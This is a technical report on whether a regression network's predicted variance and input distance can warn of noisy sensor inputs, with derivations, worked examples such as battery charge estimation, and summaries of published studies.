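# Predicted variance and input distance as warning signals when a regression network's inputs are noisy

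## Regression networks that report their own uncertainty

A regression network is a neural network that predicts a number, such as a temperature or a concentration, rather than a category. Engineers use such networks as virtual sensors, which estimate a quantity that is hard to measure from several that are easy to measure. A standard example is estimating the charge left in a battery from its current, voltage and temperature. If the temperature sensor begins to fail and its readings jitter around the true value, the network still produces estimates, but they get worse. The operator wants the output to show some sign of this before anyone relies on a bad estimate.

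An ordinary network gives no such sign, because it outputs a single number whatever the state of its sensors, and a faulty sensor can cause large errors. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of model on nine datasets, including the battery dataset, corrupting one input channel at a time in ten different ways and at twenty severities. Under at least one corruption, every model did worse than a baseline that always predicts the training average. They also point out that faulty readings can stay within the physically valid range, so a simple range check would miss them.

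Two signals might serve as warnings when a regression network's inputs are noisy. The network can output a variance with each estimate, and a separate calculation can measure how far the input lies from the training data.

### The variance output and its loss

The two-output design dates to 1994, when Nix and Weigend added a second output unit to an ordinary regression network in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*. They assumed that each observed target equals a function of the input plus Gaussian noise whose variance may differ from input to input. The original unit estimates the mean, $\mu(x)$, and the added unit estimates the variance, $\sigma^2(x)$, using an exponential to keep it positive. Newer versions often use the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, instead.

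Pourkamali-Anaraki, Husseini and Stapleton (2024), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) for Modeling Aleatoric Uncertainty in Scientific Machine Learning*, call such a network a probabilistic neural network. Specht (1990), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks*, had already used the name for a classifier that has one unit for each training example, with a Gaussian bump around that example. To classify a new input, the classifier adds up the bumps for each category and compares the totals. It has no variance output, and this report does not discuss it further.

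Training the variance output poses a puzzle. The data contain a target for the mean, namely the observed value $y$, but nobody has measured a target for the variance. The negative log-likelihood gets round this by scoring both outputs together, according to how probable they make the observed target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2(x) + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

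The first term is the squared error divided by twice the predicted variance, so a given error adds more to the loss when the predicted variance is small. Minimising this term alone would push the variance towards infinity. The logarithm of the variance prevents that by adding to the loss as the variance grows, and the remaining term is a constant that doesn't affect training. If the estimate of the battery's charge is off by 3 percentage points, then, leaving the constant aside, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5 and a variance of 100 gives 2.35. The lowest possible loss, 1.60, comes at a variance of 9, which is the squared error.

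A single example has only one error, but across many training examples with similar inputs, the best variance to predict is their average squared error, which serves as the missing target. Bramlage and Curio (2025) state formally in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* that the loss reaches its minimum only when both outputs match the true mean and the true variance. If the variance is fixed at one value for all inputs, the loss reduces to ordinary squared error.

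Dividing by the variance also changes how the network learns the mean, because examples from noisy regions influence the fit less. Nix and Weigend considered this a benefit, but they also found a problem with it. Early in training, some errors are large only because the network has not yet learned the mean for those examples. The network then assigns them a large variance and hardly learns from them afterwards. To avoid this, Nix and Weigend trained the mean alone on half the data, then the variance on the other half with the mean frozen, and only then both together.

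A network's predicted mean and variance are enough to calculate an interval. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, use the usual method, which for a 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. If the predicted charge is 62% and the predicted variance is 4, the standard deviation is 2 and the interval runs from 58.7% to 65.3%.

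The method works well on clean test problems. Pourkamali-Anaraki and colleagues generated data from $y = x^3$ plus noise whose standard deviation grew from 0.1 at $x=-1$ to 0.3 at $x=1$. The best of the 16 architectures they tried produced intervals that correctly widened with $x$, though they were slightly too wide overall. The worst followed the curve, but its intervals were much too wide at small $x$, so the quality of the variance output depends on the network's size. In this test the inputs were exact, and the noise was in the target and well represented in the training data. The failing temperature sensor differs because its noise enters through the input and may be absent from the training data.

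### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the target that remains however much training data there is, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the best model, and more information can in principle reduce it. The most familiar short definition is from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which describes epistemic uncertainty as what enough data can explain away.

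The variance output is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is usually estimated by ensemble spread, the variance of the mean predictions that several separately trained networks give for one input. The total predictive variance is the sum of the two. However, the variance output can also include error from a poor fit, because it learns from the network's errors whatever their cause. Nix and Weigend applied their network to measurements of a laser whose only known noise was the rounding error of an 8-bit recording, and much of the variance the network predicted came from its own poor fit.

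A confidence interval accounts for the gap between the fitted function and the true one, while a prediction interval accounts for the gap between the fitted function and the observed target. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* shows that the second gap equals the first plus the noise, so a proper prediction interval always encloses the confidence interval. An interval built from aleatoric variance alone leaves out the gap between the fitted and true functions, so it is too narrow wherever the fit is uncertain.

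The definition of epistemic uncertainty also needs a qualification, because more data of the same kind may not reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. Data from the first region carry no information about the bit, but one observation from the second reveals it. The uncertainty about the second region's label is epistemic because knowing the bit would remove it. Similarly, another thousand summer drives may give a battery network no information about winter, while a few drives on cold mornings would. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

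*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two words for several distinct quantities. It lists as misleading Kendall and Gal's claim that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. That claim needs to be tested for each signal before an alarm relies on it.

### Where sensor noise belongs

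Input noise is random error added to the input features, with a stated standard deviation or covariance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) writes $Z$ for the error-free features and $X$ for the readings, and shows that predicting from $X$ instead of $Z$ raises the aleatoric uncertainty. In the thermometer example, a noisy reading of 20 °C is compatible with a range of true temperatures, each with its own battery charge. Collecting more noisy readings from other batteries will not narrow that range, but a better thermometer would. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue more generally that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting, including which features the learner has, and that changing the setting can turn one kind into the other.

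Uncertainty about the target grows when a sensor becomes noisy, but the network's variance output does not necessarily grow with it. If the training readings had the same noise, the variance output was fitted to errors that already include its effect. If the noise appears only in operation, the network has learned the variance for clean readings, and the loss function has not trained it to output a larger one for noisy readings.

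An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data, and a noisy input may or may not be one. A thermometer that reads 25 °C when the true temperature is 15 °C gives a wrong but ordinary input, whereas a reading of 90 °C would stand out. Noise can also produce a combination of channel values that never occurred in training, even though each value looks normal on its own. Conversely, an accurate sensor on an unusually cold day gives an out-of-distribution input with no noise.

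The benchmark by Brandt and colleagues rescales every channel to a standard deviation of 1 and, at full severity, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. If the clean channel is itself Gaussian, roughly 47% of the noisy readings still fall within two standard deviations of the training mean, compared with 95% of clean readings. At a fifth of full severity, about 91% do. These percentages somewhat understate how much the noisy inputs differ from clean ones, because the models take a whole window of time steps as input, and independent errors make the window jagged even when each reading is plausible.

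*MGSB* (2026), a study of two-phase flow in pipelines, distinguishes test windows that are only corrupted from those that are also out of distribution. It corrupts every test window with Gaussian noise and missing features, then computes the window's Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the training data scaled by the data's covariance. A window counts as out of distribution only if this distance exceeds a threshold tied to the median training distance.

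### Coverage and AUROC

Coverage is the share of true targets that fall inside the predicted intervals. If a network gives 200 intervals at the 90% level and 168 of them contain the true value, the coverage is 84% and the intervals are too narrow. Because coverage is an average, it can hide poor performance on noisy inputs. Suppose 900 predictions come from clean readings and 100 from noisy ones, and the intervals contain 846 of the clean targets and 54 of the noisy ones. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but an operator who relies on the intervals when the sensor is failing will be wrong almost half the time. Coverage can also be high simply because the intervals are too wide to be useful.

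AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two battery estimates are badly wrong and have predicted standard deviations of 4 and 2, while three good estimates have 1, 1.5 and 3. The bad estimate has the larger standard deviation in five of the six possible pairs of a bad and a good estimate, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing all five standard deviations by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged but shrinks the intervals to a tenth of their width, so coverage drops sharply.

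Whoever runs the test decides which cases count as bad, and the results depend on that choice. Bramlage and Curio worked with networks that estimate depth in photographs and counted mirror-flipped images as bad. Their variance estimator, fitted to an already trained network, reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.97 for an ensemble of five networks. These figures measure how well each method detects unfamiliar inputs. A score that detects flipped images might still do poorly at identifying the images with the largest depth errors.

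### Three questions to ask of a signal

A warning signal should at least rise with the noise, but in the same model one signal may rise while another does not. In *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026) modelled the ageing of insulation in electrical transformers with a network that outputs a mean and a variance. As measurement noise increased, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty grew and the epistemic part stayed stable, so someone watching only the epistemic part would have missed the change.

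The predicted standard deviation can rise with input noise and still be too small. Suppose noise raises the typical error from 2 points to 10, while the predicted standard deviation rises only from 2 to 3. Coverage of the 90% intervals then drops to about 38%. *DnNP* (2026), a paper on networks that predict from a set of example points, derives how uncertainty about the true input increases the correct predictive variance. It also proves that a model that treats the measured input as exact and keeps its noise variance fixed can never match the correct distribution when that uncertainty carries through to the output.

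Predicted variance can have the right size on average and still be a weak guide to individual errors. Nix and Weigend generated one of their datasets themselves, so they knew the true standard deviation at every input. On fresh data, its correlation with the actual size of the errors was only 0.58, and their network's estimate came close, at 0.55. Chance limits this correlation, since half of all Gaussian errors are smaller than 0.67 standard deviations, however large the standard deviation is. When Bramlage and Curio gave their variance estimator more data, its likelihood and calibration improved, but the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the actual errors fell. Distance can also miss errors. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) states that a simulated accident can go wrong while every predicted state stays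 close to the training data.

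## How much the variance should rise when the input is noisy

Nobody can judge whether a predicted variance rises enough without knowing the correct rise, which follows from a short calculation. Let $x$ be the noisy reading and $x^*$ the clean input behind it, such as the true temperature of a battery. The target depends on the clean input:

$$y = f(x^*) + \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the true function and $\varepsilon$ is target noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$. If the target noise is independent of the sensor's error, it adds to the spread that comes from not knowing the clean input:

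$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \sigma_y^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f(x^*) \mid x)$$

The first term would remain even with a perfect sensor. The second is the variance of $f$ over the clean inputs that could have produced the reading, and input noise should raise the predicted variance by this amount.

When the noise is small, $f$ is close to a straight line over that range. The second term is then roughly the squared slope times the variance of the clean input around the reading. With several inputs, the gradient takes the place of the slope and a covariance matrix $S$ takes the place of the variance:

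$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x^*) \mid x) \approx \nabla f^\top S \, \nabla f$$

Suppose $f(x) = x^2$, the target-noise variance is 0.25, and the clean input is Gaussian around the reading with standard deviation 0.1. At $x = 3$ the slope is 6, so the input noise adds $36 \times 0.01 = 0.36$ and the variance should rise from 0.25 to about 0.61. At $x = 0$ the slope is zero, and the input noise adds only 0.0002 by exact calculation. A network that kept its variance at 0.25 would be right at $x = 0$, but at $x = 3$ its 90% intervals would cover only about 71% of the targets. A variance that doesn't rise as a sensor gets noisier is therefore a fault only where the function is steep.

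*Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise* (McHutchon and Rasmussen, 2011) built the slope formula into Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts a mean and a variance by comparing a new input with the training points. The paper tested this on 60 points from a nearly square wave, which is flat in most places and very steep in between, with input noise of standard deviation 0.3 and target noise of 0.05. An ordinary Gaussian process, which assumes exact inputs and equal target noise everywhere, treated the scatter on the steep parts as target noise. It estimated that noise at 0.16, which made its intervals far too wide on the flat parts. The corrected model estimated the target noise at 0.052 and the input noise at 0.305 from the same data.

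They also compared a model that learns a varying noise level from the scatter of the training points, much as a variance output does. Its intervals were too narrow on two steep stretches where the training points happened to have small errors. The slope formula avoids this problem because it needs only an accurate mean. On 1,000 noisy test measurements, the average log probability (higher is better) was 0.419 for the ordinary process, 0.740 for the model with learned noise and 0.885 for the corrected process.

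### What a reading implies about the clean input

The spread of the clean input given the reading is smaller than the sensor noise, because the reading is not the only information. Temperatures that were common in the past are also more likely now. *DnNP* gives the result for the Gaussian case. If clean inputs have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the sensor adds noise with covariance $\Gamma$, the clean input given the reading is Gaussian with

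$$S = (\Sigma^{-1} + \Gamma^{-1})^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = S\,(\Sigma^{-1} m + \Gamma^{-1} x)$$

Suppose battery temperatures average 15 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 4 °C. After a reading of 25 °C, the best estimate of the true temperature is 23 °C, with a standard deviation of 3.6 °C. The estimate shifts towards the average because a reading far above average is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one. The $x^2$ example left out this shift, which is reasonable when the noise is small compared with the natural spread of the inputs.

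The correct variance therefore levels off as the thermometer gets noisier. The uncertainty about the temperature cannot exceed the 8 °C spread from before the reading, and when it reaches that limit, the best prediction ignores the thermometer.

A network that treats its readings as exact does not level off in this way, because it keeps following them. Its expected squared error has a third part, the squared gap between its prediction and the best one:

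$$\sigma_y^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f(x^*) \mid x) + \big(\mu(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x^*) \mid x]\big)^2$$

In the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, each channel has a standard deviation of 1 and the strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the channel is Gaussian and the function is a straight line of slope 1, this noise should add 0.9 to the variance around the best prediction. But if a network has learned the line exactly and treats the noisy channel as clean, its average squared error grows by 9. A warning signal for this network has to match the larger figure, because the operator relies on the network's actual prediction.

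### The cost of a fixed variance

*DnNP* also calculates what a model loses by leaving the input-noise term out. Consider a model that keeps its variance at $\sigma_y^2$ but may choose any mean. Its expected negative log-likelihood exceeds that of the correct distribution by at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v}{\sigma_y^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{v}{\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

where $v$ is the correct variance. The expression is zero when $v$ equals $\sigma_y^2$ and positive whenever input noise makes $v$ larger. No improvement to the mean can remove it, and a misplaced mean adds a further penalty. In the $x^2$ example at $x = 3$, the ratio $v/\sigma_y^2$ is 2.44 and the bound is about 0.27 nats, the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithm is natural. This means that the correct distribution gives the observed targets about 1.3 times as much probability density, as a geometric average. At $x = 0$ the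 bound is practically zero.

For small noise the bound has a simpler form. If the clean input has the same standard deviation $\tau$ around its estimate in every direction, the bound is approximately

$$\frac{\tau^4 \, \lVert \nabla f \rVert^4}{4\sigma_y^4}$$

so doubling the noise multiplies the loss by 16, and so does doubling the slope. With $\tau = 0.03$ at $x = 3$, this gives 0.0042 nats, close to the 0.0039 from the full expression. With $\tau = 0.1$ it gives 0.52, nearly twice the correct 0.27. The approximation fails there because the added variance, 0.36, is already larger than the target noise.

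The theorem applies only to models with a fixed variance, whereas a variance output can change from input to input.

The paper proposes a neural process, a type of example-based network, with an added denoiser network that turns each reading into a distribution over clean inputs. The model draws clean inputs and predicts from each one, so its output includes the spread of $f$ across them without a slope formula. If the denoiser and the fitted function are exact, the model gives the correct predictive distribution.

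The main practical test used 34 air-quality sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts. The models used location and weather readings to predict the logarithm of fine-particle concentration at sensors excluded from training. The input noise came from the manufacturer's specifications, ±0.2 °C for temperature and ±1.8% for relative humidity.

| Inputs besides location | Log-likelihood loss, ordinary | Log-likelihood loss, denoising | Typical error, ordinary | Typical error, denoising |
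|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | 1.098 | 0.296 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| Temperature | 1.038 | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.337 |
| Both | 0.925 | 0.351 | 0.430 | 0.348 |

Root mean squared error fell by up to 30%. The paper also reports a fall of up to 73% in the log-likelihood loss, but that percentage means little because the loss's zero point depends on the units of the target. The absolute gain of 0.57 to 0.80 nats per prediction is substantial, and probably too large to come from the missing variance term, since a thermometer accurate to 0.2 °C adds little uncertainty about the temperature on a summer day. The random draws during training may also have made the fitted function smoother, which would explain why the mean improved so much.

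A second test, on sea-level pressure at 29 Californian weather stations, supports the same conclusion. With location and temperature as inputs, the typical error fell from 0.052 to 0.036, while the log-likelihood loss stayed the same. The air-quality gains are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they do little to show that its variance responds correctly to noise.

The denoising model needs the noise covariance, but a rough value is enough. On simulated functions with a true input-noise standard deviation of 0.3, the typical error stayed between 0.363 and 0.406 when the assumed value ranged from half to twice the true one. When the model learned the noise level, its estimate rose with the true level but was slightly too high. Each noise level in these simulations had its own trained model, so the results don't cover a sensor that gets noisier after training.

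### Learning the clean function from noisy data

To work out the effect of a new noise level, a model needs the true function of the clean input, which ordinary training on noisy readings does not provide. The best prediction from noisy readings is a flattened version of that function, for the same reason that the estimate of 25 °C moved to 23 °C. A model trained this way therefore predicts too low at the top of the range and too high at the bottom. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) puts the loss of slope at 50% when the noise is as large as the spread of the true inputs.

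Flattening is optimal as long as the noise in operation matches the noise in training. If someone replaces the thermometer with a better one, the flattened function is wrong. A model can also shift its reliance from one channel to another. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* explains that related features with less error pick up part of a noisy feature's effect. A battery network trained with a poor thermometer may therefore infer temperature largely from voltage, in which case further thermometer noise should raise its variance less.

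Errors-in-variables models try to recover the clean function by treating the true inputs as unknowns and estimating them together with the function. This approach has a long history in statistics, including a 1943 method by Deming. The 2025 paper applies it to neural networks by adjusting an estimated true input for each training example along with the network's weights. This requires the noise levels of both the input and the target. The fitted function can have the right slope even if the estimates of individual true inputs remain poor.

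Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, represented each true input by a distribution instead of a single estimate, and also used a distribution over network weights. Their predictive variance has three parts. The first, which is epistemic, is the variance across weights, averaged over possible true inputs. The second, which is aleatoric and comes from the input noise, is the variance across possible true inputs, averaged over weights. The third is the variance of the target noise, $\sigma_y^2$.

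They argue that the third part, $\sigma_y^2$, belongs in the total only if the aim is to predict a noisy measurement of the target. An operator usually wants the battery's true charge, and an interval for that should leave out $\sigma_y^2$ but keep the input-noise part. Leaving it out makes the proportional rise under noise much larger. In the $x^2$ example, if the function is known exactly, the variance at $x = 3$ goes from 0 to 0.36 instead of from 0.25 to 0.61.

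Martin and Elster could not get their model to learn the input noise reliably. Its estimate often shrank to zero during training, because the likelihood has no upper limit if the input noise is zero. They therefore fixed the ratio of input noise to target noise in advance, but had no general method for choosing it.

McHutchon and Rasmussen could separate input noise from target noise because their square wave had both steep and flat parts. If the slope is the same everywhere, input noise raises the scatter equally at all inputs and looks the same as target noise. An engineer modelling such a function has to get the input noise level from another source. One exception is a model that predicts the next reading of the same sensor, where input and target have equal noise and one estimate serves for both.

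Wright developed a Bayesian treatment of noisy inputs for neural networks in *Neural network regression with input uncertainty* (1998) and a journal article, *Bayesian approach to neural-network modeling with input uncertainty* (1999). A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Wright approximated that distribution by a Gaussian around the best weights and showed that small, symmetric input noise adds one term, which depends on the noise variance, to the usual error bar. The 1998 paper also describes a method that samples the true inputs and the weights together to recover the function of the clean input. Both methods need a model of the noise process.

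*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) covers networks that receive the noise level as a second input, and describes Wright's test problems as simplistic. Cornford, Wright and colleagues followed up Wright's work in *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty* (2000), where they applied the sampling method to satellite radar measurements used to predict wind over the sea.

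Pavone, Svensson and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian uncertainty calculation in neural network inference of ion and electron temperature*, wrote out Wright's error bar for a fusion experiment, Wendelstein 7-X in Germany:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + g^\top A^{-1} g + \sigma_x^2 \, h^\top h$$

The first term is the noise in the training targets, and the second is the uncertainty about the weights. The third is the input-noise variance times the squared length of $h$, the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The networks estimated plasma temperatures from X-ray images. In the example shown, input noise accounted for up to 50% of the error bar in one temperature profile and 10% to 30% in the other. The error bars did not deviate systematically from those of the slower full Bayesian calculation, so the input-noise term was about the right size in this application.

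### Adding a known covariance to the variance output

The same term can correct an ordinary two-output network without retraining. Let $J$ be the row of slopes of the predicted mean with respect to each input channel. If the sensor noise has covariance $\Gamma$, the corrected variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}(x) = \sigma^2(x) + J \, \Gamma \, J^\top$$

If the predicted charge changes by 0.5 percentage points per degree and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 4 °C, the second term is $0.25 \times 16 = 4$. Adding it to a variance output of 4 widens the 90% interval from ±3.3 points to ±4.7. The slopes come from the network itself, which is appropriate because they determine how far the noise moves its prediction.

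How much the variance should rise depends on the covariance of the noise between channels as well as the size of each channel's noise. Suppose a network's output depends on two thermometers, with slopes of +0.5 and −0.5, and each thermometer has noise with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If the errors are independent, they add 8 to the variance. If both thermometers always have the same error, for instance because they share a faulty voltage supply, the errors cancel and the variance should not rise.

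*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tested a method combining a variance output with a propagated covariance on eight standard regression datasets, aiming for 95% coverage. The combined method reached 94% or 95% coverage on all eight and had the narrowest intervals on five. On Boston house prices, its average interval width was 0.25, compared with 0.55 for the variance output alone, and both reached 94% coverage. The comparison used ordinary test data at one noise setting, so it supports the combined intervals but does not show whether they widen correctly as a sensor degrades.

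The formula counts noise twice if the training readings were already noisy, because the variance output then includes that noise. In that case, the second term should include only the increase in $\Gamma$ since training. For a straight-line fit, that term then equals exactly the average rise in squared error.

The other condition is a bigger problem for a warning system, because someone has to supply $\Gamma$. The formula widens the interval for a known noise level, but it can't detect that a thermometer has started to fail. An engineer could estimate the current noise from the scatter of recent readings, but only if the true temperature changes slowly.

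### Where the linear approximation breaks down

The slope formula assumes that the function is nearly straight across the range of the noise. For $f(x) = x^2$, the exact added variance is $4x^2s^2 + 2s^4$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the clean input around the reading. The slope formula gives only the first term. With $s = 1$ at $x = 0$, the variance should rise from 0.25 to 2.25, but the formula predicts no rise. At $x = 3$, the same noise adds 38 and the formula gives 36, so the error is serious mainly near peaks and troughs.

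Many networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, point out that the formula is exact for leaky ReLU networks as long as the noise doesn't push any unit's input across zero. When it does, the formula can miss variance entirely. For example, if an ordinary ReLU unit's input has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a variance of zero because the slope at the mean is zero, but the true variance of the unit's output is about 0.30.

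Such errors often cancel across a whole network. Diamzon and Venturi compared the formula with 100,000 random draws on networks of up to 20 layers. Its means and variances stayed accurate even for large noise, and its correlations between outputs were off by at most 0.05. But at noise amplitudes of about 1 or more, some output distributions became lopsided with heavier tails, so an interval that assumes a Gaussian shape could miss extreme targets more often than it should.

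Petersen and colleagues measured the overlap between the calculated and true output distributions for a small network that classifies irises. The overlap fell from 98% at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 to 87% at 1 and 76% at 10. Running the network on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and measuring the spread of the outputs avoids the straight-line assumption. With only 100 copies, though, this was less accurate than the formula at every noise level Petersen and colleagues tried. Pavone and colleagues drew a million samples from ten networks and found that the means and standard deviations differed from the formula's by at most about 10%.

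Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024) report a less favourable result in *Unified Uncertainties*. They trained classifiers on a two-dimensional toy problem with input noise of 0.1, then raised the noise in steps to 1.0. With random sampling, the part of the uncertainty that they attribute to the input increased. With the slope formula, that part hardly changed and the epistemic part increased instead. For a fixed network, the formula's term must grow with the square of the noise, so the propagated variance was probably counted as epistemic. An alarm based only on the formula's input part would still have missed the increase in noise.

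The approximation fails most clearly when a network's output becomes its next input, as in an hour-by-hour forecast. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, extended the formula to include uncertain weights and applied it at each step to simulated chaotic systems. The calculated variance soon grew so large that the predictions became unstable. They got stable results by tracking a set of sample points and periodically redrawing them from the calculated distributions. The interval needs tuning, because redrawing too rarely brings the instability back and redrawing too often makes the uncertainty too small.

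## What the variance output does with a perturbed input

The battery network receives only a single number from the thermometer, however noisy the thermometer is, so it processes an inaccurate reading of 25 °C exactly as it would an accurate one. After training, the variance output is a fixed function of the readings, written below as $s(x)$ instead of $\sigma^2(x)$. If the true temperature is 20 °C and the sensor's error is +5 °C, the network returns $s(25)$ instead of $s(20)$, and $s(25)$ may be larger than, smaller than or equal to $s(20)$.

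The average response to noise depends on how $s$ curves. Let $x^*$ be the clean input and $\delta$ the sensor's error, with mean zero and covariance $\Gamma$. For small errors,

$$s(x^*+\delta) \approx s(x^*) + \nabla s^\top \delta + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 s \,\delta$$

where $\nabla^2 s$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Positive and negative errors cancel in the middle term, which leaves

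$$\mathbb{E}[s(x^*+\delta)] \approx s(x^*) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma\,\nabla^2 s)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single input channel, the last term is half the noise variance times the second derivative of $s$.

If $s(x) = 0.1 + 0.2x$, the second derivative is zero and noise does not raise the average predicted variance. At $x^* = 2$, for example, readings of 1.5 and 2.5 give variances of 0.4 and 0.6, which average to the clean value of 0.5. If the true function is $f(x) = 3x$ and the network has learned it exactly, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds $9 \times 0.25 = 2.25$ to the expected squared error, raising it from 0.5 to 2.75. The average predicted variance stays at 0.5, and the coverage of the 90% intervals drops to about 52%.

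If $s$ is curved, input noise can raise or lower its average. With the same noise, $s(x) = 0.1 + 0.2x^2$ rises by 0.05 on average, while $s(x) = 0.9 - 0.2x^2$ falls by 0.05 near its peak at zero. It falls because the training data were noisiest at the peak, so any sensor error moves the reading towards inputs with a smaller variance. Both changes are tiny compared with the extra error of 2.25, and they are unrelated to it, because the extra error depends on the slope of $f$ and the change in the variance output depends on the curvature of $s$.

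The function that keeps the variance positive also adds some curvature. If the output is exponential and the logarithm of the variance is linear in the input with slope 1, Gaussian input noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the predicted variance by 13% on average, whatever $f$ looks like. In a ReLU network, the rest of the curvature is at the kinks between linear pieces, where second derivatives do not exist. For such a network, averaging $s$ over many randomly perturbed copies of the input is safer than using the formula.

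Input noise makes the variance output fluctuate even when its average doesn't change. The variance of $s$ across readings is roughly $\nabla s^\top \Gamma \, \nabla s$, so in the straight-line example the output fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An engineer could monitor this fluctuation, but the raw thermometer readings would show the same noise more directly.

### What training fixes

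On familiar inputs, the loss pushes $s$ towards the average squared error of the predicted mean. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, split that quantity into two parts. When the target noise has the same variance $\sigma_y^2$ everywhere, the best single value for the predicted variance is on average

$$\sigma_y^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\mu(x))^2\big]$$

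so the output overstates the noise by the mean's own squared error. They also point out that the loss implicitly assumes exact inputs. Their remedy estimates the noise in each training target and subtracts it, while forcing the estimates to average zero. This removes the part of the excess that comes from a constant offset in the mean, but in their tests the estimated variance was still usually too high. For a warning signal the excess is no great loss, since an operator wants to know about errors of both kinds.

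Zhang and colleagues found noise in the inputs harder to identify than noise in the targets, because the network transforms input noise nonlinearly before it reaches the output. They did identify it with a model of a dynamic system, where the same noise source affects both input and target.

$s$ already includes the effect of noise in the training readings, but only at the level it had during training. Suppose the thermometer's noise had a standard deviation of 2 °C when the engineer collected the data, and the predicted charge changes by half a point per degree. The noise contributed about 1 to the learned variance. If the thermometer deteriorates until its noise has a standard deviation of 4 °C, the contribution to the squared error rises to about 4, while the variance output still includes only about 1.

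Most datasets contain one target per input, which makes it hard to check how well the variance output learns the spread in its training data. Pourkamali-Anaraki and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simulator of fibre-reinforced composites, which are resins strengthened with thin fibres. The simulator drops fibres into a small region at random and lets them collide until they settle, so the same settings produce a different arrangement each time. The researchers ran it about 50 times on each of 23,465 combinations of seven settings. They trained on four fifths of the combinations, roughly a million examples, and tested on the rest.

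The predicted means matched the averages of the repeated runs with an R² near 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The widths of the predicted 90% intervals had a correlation of nearly 0.80 with the observed widths. With eight units per layer, this correlation rose from 0.613 with one hidden layer to 0.781 with three. On a standard three-input test function with artificial noise, the correlation was 0.826. An ordinary Gaussian process had a correlation slightly below zero on the cubic dataset, although its mean was as accurate as the network's.

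This correlation is good evidence that a variance output can learn which inputs have the most variable targets, but weaker evidence about the size of the intervals, because a correlation ignores scale. The observed width is the range from the smallest to the largest output. For 50 Gaussian draws, that range averages about 4.5 standard deviations, whereas a 90% interval spans 3.3. A perfect network's intervals would therefore be about a quarter narrower than the observed widths.

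The study did not test noisy inputs or unfamiliar ones. The settings were numbers that the researchers gave the simulator, so they had no measurement error, and the test combinations came from the same collection as the training ones. The results show how $s$ behaves at inputs like those in training, but not what happens when an error moves the input.

### Why images differ from sensor values

A network could learn to predict a larger variance for noisier inputs if it could detect the noise level from the input. This is usually possible with a photograph, because neighbouring pixels in a clean picture tend to have similar values and sensor noise makes them differ. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains thousands of neighbouring pairs, enough to estimate the noise level to within a few per cent wherever the scene is smooth. If the training set includes pictures at several noise levels, the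 network can link this graininess to larger errors and predict a larger variance. Without such pictures, minimising the loss does not require the network to learn this link.

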